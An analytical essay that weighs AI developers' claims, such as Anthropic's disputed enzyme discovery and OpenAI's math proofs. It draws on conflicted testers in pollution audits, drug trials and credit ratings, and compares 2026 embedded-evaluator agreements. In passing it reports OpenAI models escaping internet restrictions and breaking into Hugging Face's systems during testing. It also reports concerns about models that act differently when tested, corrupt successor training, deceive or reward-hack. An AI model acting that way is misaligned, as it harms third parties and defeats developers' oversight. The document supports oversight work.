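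The press conveyed the uncertainty about the system's function better than the uncertainty about Claude's role. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) at least attributed the claim to the company in its headline. Zhang Mengran's story in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), did not. Its headline means "Humans gave only high-level search directions, and AI agents autonomously discovered an unknown enzyme system". The story did warn that nobody had shown that ART could edit genes, but its only outside expert was Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT whose favourable comments Anthropic had published in its announcement.

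Another early story, SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026), said beneath its headline that the enzymes' function was unknown. Its opening sentence then described them as enzymes "that work in a new way", which nobody had shown. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) appeared after other scientists had publicly disputed the discovery, yet its subheading called the work "a major advancement" because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own. Four stories are too few to measure the press as a whole, but they show that news coverage can include a caveat without challenging the disputed part of a claim.

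Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist from the University of Copenhagen, raised the main objection. He told The New York Times, in a story The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. According to Bot Mutiny's account of that story, Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had known about the repeats for more than a year without publishing. He worried that Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models.

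Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team could not see those transcripts. Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), a CNN story, quotes Mestre calling the two results "essentially the same finding", though he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

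Much of the disagreement becomes clearer when one separates the parts of Anthropic's claim.

| Part of the claim | Evidence so far | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats exist | Anthropic and the Copenhagen team both report them | Other biologists examining the same DNA sequences |
| The system was new to science | Anthropic knows of no published description; the Copenhagen team had unpublished work | Dated research records, and agreement on whether unpublished work counts |
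| Claude found it with little human help | Anthropic's transcripts and its own account of the work | Outside inspection of the prompts, transcripts and training records |
| The system matters to biology | Its function is unknown | More laboratory experiments |

Without Anthropic's cooperation, outsiders can investigate everything in the table except Claude's role, which is what made the announcement a story about AI. The overlap with Mestre's work is weak evidence that Claude learned from his conversations, because two groups searching similar DNA databases can easily notice the same oddity. Anthropic's denial is specific, and a false denial would be a serious risk for the company. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the training records, and Mestre has stopped using Claude.

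Other biologists objected more to the word "discovery" than to who came first. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington, who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic's best defence is that CRISPR research also began with somebody noticing unusual repeats. But most odd patterns lead to nothing like CRISPR, so the comparison led readers to picture a success that ART has not had. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises the same article, adds that it is notable for a general-purpose chatbot to narrow 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying; Anthropic could have announced that result with much less argument.

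### Claims that strangers can check

Readers need to trust a company less when it publishes something they can test. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with proof code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Readers can run the code without having access to OpenAI's model or knowing how it found the proof or who paid for the work.

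An outside reader has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean code is the one described in the paper, because Lean, a proof checker, will also accept a correct proof of an easier statement. Mathematicians have to check papers without Lean code by reading them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after releasing them.

A checked proof also leaves out much of what people want to know about the model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the number of problems it attempted at about 4,000, and OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372, or roughly 9%. A reader who saw only the successes could not have estimated that rate. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish who deserves credit for it. After OpenAI announced in September that its agents had solved a million-dollar mathematics problem, a mathematician alleged that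 its models had used some of his work without acknowledgement. Mestre's complaint is similar, although anyone can check a proof and nobody yet knows what ART does.

Claims that a model is safe are harder to check than claims about what it can do. A developer can prove that a model solved a problem by publishing the solution, but it cannot publish comparable proof that a model is unable to help with a biological weapon, because a more skilled tester might still get the model to help.

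### Do developers exaggerate danger?

Critics also accuse AI companies of overstating the dangers of their products. A frightening model sounds powerful, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more than large companies. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI released the full model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The danger was smaller than many headlines had suggested, but OpenAI had described a possible risk, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never comes.

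Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 urged companies to slow the improvement of AI models. It invites the same suspicion, because a slowdown could help a leading company keep its position. He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to verify the slowdown, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* A company that knew its warnings were empty would risk exposure by letting them in, although the proposal would let Anthropic redact proprietary information.

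The evidence that developers have understated risks is better than the evidence that they have exaggerated them, because outside reviewers have closely examined some of their claims that a risk is low. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest example. The charge of exaggeration rests more on developers' motives and a few old examples. But reviewers mostly receive reports arguing that a risk is low, and they look for dangers the developer has missed. Nobody has checked developers' warnings with the same care. A researcher could do so by collecting companies' specific, dated warnings and counting how many came true.

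## What happens in other fields when the tested party pays the tester?

Most of the evidence from AI consists of individual cases in which nobody knows what an evaluator without ties to the developer would have reported. Researchers in pollution control, medicine and finance have measured the effect of such ties by comparing paid testers' results with independent measurements of the same thing, or by studying what happened when the payment changed.

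### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit system for some of 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

Under the ordinary system, which a court introduced in 1996, plants with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator.

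The rules included several safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. The low price suggested that some auditors were not taking the measurements.

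The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, in which each plant had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. The researchers paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

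Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the ordinary system without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but 59% of the rechecks found levels above it.

| Result | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
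| Particle readings that rechecks placed in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the rechecks would also have shown a cluster of readings just below the limit. They did not, so auditors seem to have chosen figures that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports revealed no such fabrication. But when a developer's estimate falls just below its own threshold, readers may likewise ask whether the figure is accurate or was chosen to show compliance, and AI evaluations are rarely rechecked to find out.

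The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The improvement probably didn't come from better auditors choosing to work in the new system, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported fewer compliant readings in the new one. When the researchers compared these firms' readings directly with the rechecks, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

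About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports probably had the most effect on the dirtiest plants because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. More accurate AI evaluations might likewise change little if nobody acts on bad results.

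### Why no single part of the reform explains the result

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. They had too few plants to test each part separately.

Pollution readings reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered. The risk of being caught may have mattered too, since auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants if they had recently had a reading rechecked. Both findings are weaker than the main result, because the researchers did not assign these changes at random.

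The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, paying auditors from a central pool would not stop plants from looking for a lenient one. If the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor might still invent them. Without rechecks, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. A government that copied only the central pool would therefore have little reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports.

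The experiment also lasted only two years. The researchers warn that the effect could weaken if recheckers began to collude with auditors. In each year, about 30% or more of the plants submitted no audit. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, but the estimate depends on strong assumptions.

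### Company-funded drug trials

Drug and medical device companies often run or fund the studies that test their products. The broadest evidence on the effect of this funding is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covered 75 papers comparing company-funded studies with others.

Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, the first ratio would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had too little data on harms to tell whether funding made a difference.

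Standard checks of study quality did not reveal the problem. The reviewers found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomised patients or followed them up. Company-funded studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their results. A checklist for AI evaluations could miss a similar bias if it covered only how the evaluator ran the test.

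The averages alone cannot prove that funding changed any result, because a company may pay mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work. Trials that compare two companies' drugs are more revealing, because if each company's trials favour its own drug, at least one set of conclusions must be misleading.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), by Heres, Davis and colleagues, examined whether trials of newer antipsychotic drugs favoured the sponsor's drug. They removed the drugs' names and doses from the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30, it was the sponsor's. California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company’s Treatments* reports that olanzapine came out ahead of risperidone in all five trials funded by olanzapine's maker, Eli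 Lilly. Risperidone came out ahead in three of four trials funded by its maker, Janssen.

Sponsors could have produced this pattern without falsifying any data. Competitors sometimes tested risperidone at up to 12 milligrams a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had put its best range at 4 to 8 milligrams and found more side effects above that. Risperidone's own manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in some trials. Other trials limited olanzapine to 15 milligrams, which excluded its most effective dose. Giving a rival's model a poor harness in an AI benchmark would have much the same effect as testing a rival's drug at the wrong dose. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to recommend the dose, and AI developers could similarly ask each other to recommend a harness.

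Some sponsors also presented the same trial at several conferences with different lead authors, so one result could look like several independent ones. Heres and colleagues stress that most of the problems were subtle and that they could not prove any had changed an outcome. They also say that company-funded trials often have better methods and larger samples than independent ones.

### Did funding change the measurements or only the summaries?

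A later analysis found little sign that funding affected the underlying measurements. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants, and used the same outcome from each trial regardless of what the abstract emphasised. Sponsorship had a significant effect in only one comparison, between clozapine and risperidone. Excluding the company-funded trials did not change the main results. The researchers concluded that companies highlight the benefits of their own drugs in abstracts, and that choosing outcomes in advance avoids this problem.

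This is good evidence against a large bias in those measurements, but the 78 trials covered many pairs of drugs, so the analysis could have missed a moderate bias. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) used a different set of trials, which also included antidepressants and comparisons with a placebo. It compared trials that tested exactly the same drugs but had different funders. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, and its chance of being the most effective drug in the trial rose from 39% to about 67%.

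The antidepressant Effexor, for example, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's manufacturer funded alone. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

Most of this effect arose because companies left some trials unpublished. Trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished ones. Differences in dose, trial length and patients did not explain it. This counts against the idea that sponsors bias trials mainly by choosing bad doses, although Oostrom could test only recorded trial features.

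The finding fits the earlier example of a developer that tries several evaluators and publishes one favourable report. Medicine adopted a partial remedy in 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register a trial in advance as a condition of publication. Registration lets outsiders see which results are missing, though it does not force anyone to publish them. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after this change and among registered trials, but other pressures for openness were growing at the same time.

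### When rating agencies began charging issuers

Credit rating agencies used to charge the investors who relied on their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

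When Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not, Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. An improving economy cannot easily explain the change, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring it higher fees or bonds whose issuers had lower credit quality and so had more to gain from a better rating.

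The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the rise reduced an issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. They concluded that the conflict of interest had caused the rise.

But a higher rating can be just as accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. Its explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low because it had too little information.

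Both effects could have operated at once, since an agency might learn more from a paying client and still give that client the benefit of the doubt. Jiang and colleagues' finding about fees is a reason to suspect bias, while the better predictions of default are a reason to think the ratings became more useful overall. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, because a developer that trusts an evaluator can share internal data that a hostile outsider would never see. The 1970s evidence therefore supports checking whether evaluators with the closest relationships to developers reach more favourable conclusions about the same models, but it does not support cutting evaluators off from developers.

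### Credit ratings and the 2008 crisis

The rating agencies' later and far more serious failure involved mortgage-backed securities, which give investors a share of the payments on many home loans, and collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), many of which repackaged those securities. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The annual revenue of the three largest agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that most of the increase came from rating complex products like these.

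Many of the ratings were badly wrong. The subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007, downgraded a substantial number within a year, and by 2010 had cut many from AAA, the top grade, to junk. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 of these securities and 1,900 collateralized debt obligations. According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, the subcommittee called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis".

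The Senate report also tied the failure to issuers paying for their ratings, since accurate ratings might have put investors off the securities and reduced the agencies' profits. It found that analysts at both agencies knew about the growing risks in the mortgage market, which suggests that unconscious bias does not fully explain the failure.

Payment by issuers was only one cause of the bad ratings, which were themselves only one cause of the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said the collapse of the housing bubble set off the crisis, and blamed the bubble on low interest rates, easy credit, weak regulation and toxic mortgages. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* points out that issuers created few new subprime securities after June 2007, so S&P had little new business to win by keeping old ratings high. That is a reasonable argument about slow downgrades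 in late 2007, but it does not explain the high ratings the agencies gave earlier, while business was booming.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends issuer-pays as better than the alternatives. It found that even in these markets, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But the agencies could have ranked the securities correctly and still badly underestimated the risk of all of them. If 10% of AAA securities and 20% of the next grade defaulted, the ranking would be right, but investors who bought AAA securities because they were supposed to be almost risk-free would be misled. Similarly, AI evaluations could correctly identify the most dangerous model but understate the danger from every model.

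### Reputation, liability and other paymasters

In a separate 2013 paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but this incentive was not enough to make the ordinary system reliable. They suggest that reputation should work better in markets with only a few testers, but that recent American history shows it can fail there too without a regulator.

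The threat of legal action did not prevent the failures before 2008 either. The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 for allegedly inflating ratings to protect its revenue, and S&P settled for $1.5 billion in 2015. The settlement came at least seven years after the ratings, and by then an analyst could easily have changed jobs or retired.

Other research on ratings suggests that the amount of business at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose. Also in 2011, Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored CDO ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them. An AI evaluator could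 reduce the pressure on its judgement by keeping the people who deal with clients away from the final wording of a report.

A rating can be inaccurate even when its users pay for it. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This may be because some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating lets them earn a high yield without holding the extra capital. Similarly, if businesses were allowed to use an AI model only after it received a favourable evaluation, they might want a lenient evaluator as much as its developer did.

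Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform law Congress passed after the crisis, had done little to change the issuer-pays model.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

Similar incentives have influenced results in these fields under very different conditions, and the influence can work through the measurement, the summary or the decision to publish. Their numbers don't estimate the bias in AI evaluation, so they give no reason to expect random assignment to cut misleading AI reports by 80%, or a developer's money to make a favourable finding 1.27 times as likely.

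The Gujarat method fits benchmark scores best, because a second team could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same model version with the same settings and easily spot large differences. It fits judgements about risk less well. Two honest teams may disagree about risk, and paying evaluators to match the second team would encourage them to guess its conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues also note that methods for evaluating AI are still maturing and that state and federal authorities have not yet agreed on common criteria.

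AI models also change more often than drugs do. A trial of olanzapine still applies to the same molecule ten years later, but Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should review their findings whenever a developer updates its model. Frequent updates leave independent teams less time to repeat a test before its result is out of date.

| Field | What AI evaluation shares with it | What AI evaluation lacks |
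|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | The tested company often chooses and pays the tester, and benefits from a result just below a threshold | A physical quantity that others can measure again within days; legal limits for each pollutant; a regulator that receives the audit reports and can close a plant; dozens of certified audit firms |
| Drug trials | The sponsor can choose the conditions for a rival's product, emphasise good results and leave bad ones unpublished | A product that stays the same; widely accepted measures of success; routine registration of tests in advance; many independently funded trials |
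| Credit ratings | The tester needs private information from the company it judges, and often depends on repeat business | Defaults that eventually expose many mistakes; a familiar scale of grades; a mature market with decades of past ratings to study |

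## On what terms do outside evaluators work with developers today?

The researchers in Gujarat could assign an auditor to each plant and pay the fee themselves. Nobody has comparable power over AI developers, so evaluators negotiate their terms with the companies they will judge. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let several evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can see far more than outsiders usually could, but each developer still chooses them and keeps some control over what they examine and publish.

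### Why evaluators moved inside

During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

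Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot measure by questioning the model. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An evaluator inside the company can read records of the model's ordinary work, when it had less reason to suspect a test.

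Working on site can also answer some of the security objections to outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that evaluators can study sensitive systems on the developer's premises, under physical controls that would be impossible remotely. They can also ask staff about unexpected results. But they are more likely to come across trade secrets by accident, and the company's staff have to take time to help them.

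METR had already tried this twice on a small scale. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

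METR, for example, took no fee for its work on Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). This included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also test the model for ten business days. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text for the model's system card.

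On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

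*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several assessors would examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. The assessors would check whether the evidence supports each argument, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether the training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants developers to have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The delay makes sense when a published flaw would help attackers, but readers may underestimate the original problem unless the report describes what the assessor found before the fix.

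### The agreements compared

By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced the following arrangements. A dash marks an unknown term.

| Agreement | Payment | Developer approves the evaluator's staff | Access | Editorial control | Redaction | Duration | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic pays | — | Comparable to an employee's | — | — | Both companies plan to invest over five years | — |
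| Anthropic and METR | None | — | Employee-like, for a team of six | METR; Anthropic has no veto over conclusions | Any non-public information, in the November report | Began by October 2026 | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | — | — | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; approved employees | Apollo Research publishes two reports | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Four months | OpenAI's procedure for embedded assessors |
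| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | Model internals | Goodfire publishes some findings | Confidential information | — | OpenAI's procedure for embedded assessors |
| OpenAI and METR | None, under METR's usual policy | — | Model versions, outputs and monitoring records from one large training run | METR sets priorities within the agreed scope | Confidential information | Two assessments planned | OpenAI's procedure for embedded assessors |
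| OpenAI and Transluce | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Yes | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | Transluce, but it cannot publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | Six weeks | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

The table omits SecureBio, which Anthropic also names as an evaluator, because its terms are unknown. Anthropic is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

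Giving an evaluator wide access does not mean that readers will see more of the evidence. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's six evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Yet Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November report. Testing only the public product produces little that a developer would want to redact, but as evaluators go deeper, their findings depend more on material the company has good reasons to keep private.

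Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its arrangement with outside evaluators as a deliberate bargain. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The bargain depends more on the evaluator's independence as the access gets deeper.

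Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The comparison is useful for understanding access, but evaluators are in a very different bargaining position. American law requires a nuclear plant to admit the regulator's inspectors, while an AI developer can choose its evaluators and decide whether to invite them back.

### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

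Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and look for signs of misalignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

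Anthropic will fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said the money should ideally come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. The company was candid about this, and waiting for a better system would have delayed the evaluations, but neither point reduces the conflict of interest.

The fee is only part of Accenture's relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe for some common business use, they could give their own firm's clients a reason to cancel projects.

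Accenture's size is probably the best argument for its independence. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each payment would be only about 0.3% of that revenue. Losing a client of that size would hurt a small nonprofit much more. Accenture also has reason to find faults in Claude, because it uses Claude itself and would have to deal with angry clients if their systems failed. Faculty also has relevant experience, having supplied computational-biology tasks for an earlier Claude evaluation.

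But the people who decide how to word a report may have more at stake than the firm as a whole. Moore and colleagues observed that an auditor's career can depend on a client that the firm could do without. A bad report would also hurt the manager of Accenture's Claude business much more than the company's total revenue suggests. The argument from Accenture's size is therefore strongest if the company keeps its evaluators' pay, promotion and reporting lines independent of the people who sell Claude services.

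On the day of the announcement, many evaluators and researchers said in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other "significant commercial business" with the companies it evaluates. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition. Four weeks later, Anthropic published its own criteria, under which an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could satisfy the rule on financial dependence and still fail the letter's stricter condition.

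Anthropic could address part of this concern by disclosing who can end the contract and who controls the final report. It wrote in September that many details of embedded evaluation were still undecided and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. That is a reason to withhold judgement on how Accenture will behave, but Accenture and Anthropic already have business ties.

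### Transluce's unpaid pilot at OpenAI

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has agreed to work unpaid at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. Its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in enough detail for readers to judge how much control OpenAI keeps.

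OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They will see raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

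That list of requests is valuable because readers can learn from a refusal. Suppose Transluce asks for records of every time one of OpenAI's tests missed a deceptive answer, and OpenAI provides half of them. The list would let readers see that OpenAI withheld the rest and ask why, though they still would not know what those records contain. Without it, they might assume that Transluce chose a small sample.

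The restriction on internal-only models is more serious. Transluce can study at least one such model but cannot publish any results about it. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive behaviour in a released model but only 40% in a newer internal one. The public report could include only the first figure, although the second would be more relevant to the risks OpenAI currently faces. Apollo Research argues for embedding evaluators largely because of dangers that arise before release, so this restriction removes some of the main benefit for the public.

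The restriction is understandable, since results about an unreleased model could reveal OpenAI's plans to competitors. Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an oversight body that can question the company's executives. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee if OpenAI's staff and executives do not resolve them. The committee therefore has a chance to act on a bad result even if the company's managers do not, but people outside OpenAI cannot judge its response if they never learn what the findings were.

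Transluce may also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers who know that important evidence is missing can be more cautious, but they may not learn from the statement whether that evidence would make the model look safer or more dangerous.

Comparing Transluce's terms with Accenture's helps separate payment from other forms of control. A paid evaluator with a strong contract could publish more than an unpaid one with a weak contract. Transluce charges nothing, but it needs OpenAI's agreement to return for the broader assessment it hopes to do in early 2027.

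### Did OpenAI deliver employee-like access?

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had chosen Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its first phase of embedded assessments. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within the agreed scope, METR can choose its own priorities and run new experiments as it learns more.

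Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. They will check whether training gives models a reason to do so, whether difficult tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's visible reasoning would reveal it.

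Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He thought the programme might still satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, which supports his reading for its own agreement.

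Critics were especially concerned about evaluators' access to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service its staff use. An employee can notice a worrying discussion there without knowing what to look for, while an evaluator who has to request specific records may never learn about it.

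Apollo Research's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem privately therefore couldn't do so without OpenAI first learning of the contact. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, but this does not help someone who is afraid of being identified.

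Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI restricts what Apollo can publish even from approved conversations. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that staff once ignored a warning from a monitoring system, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

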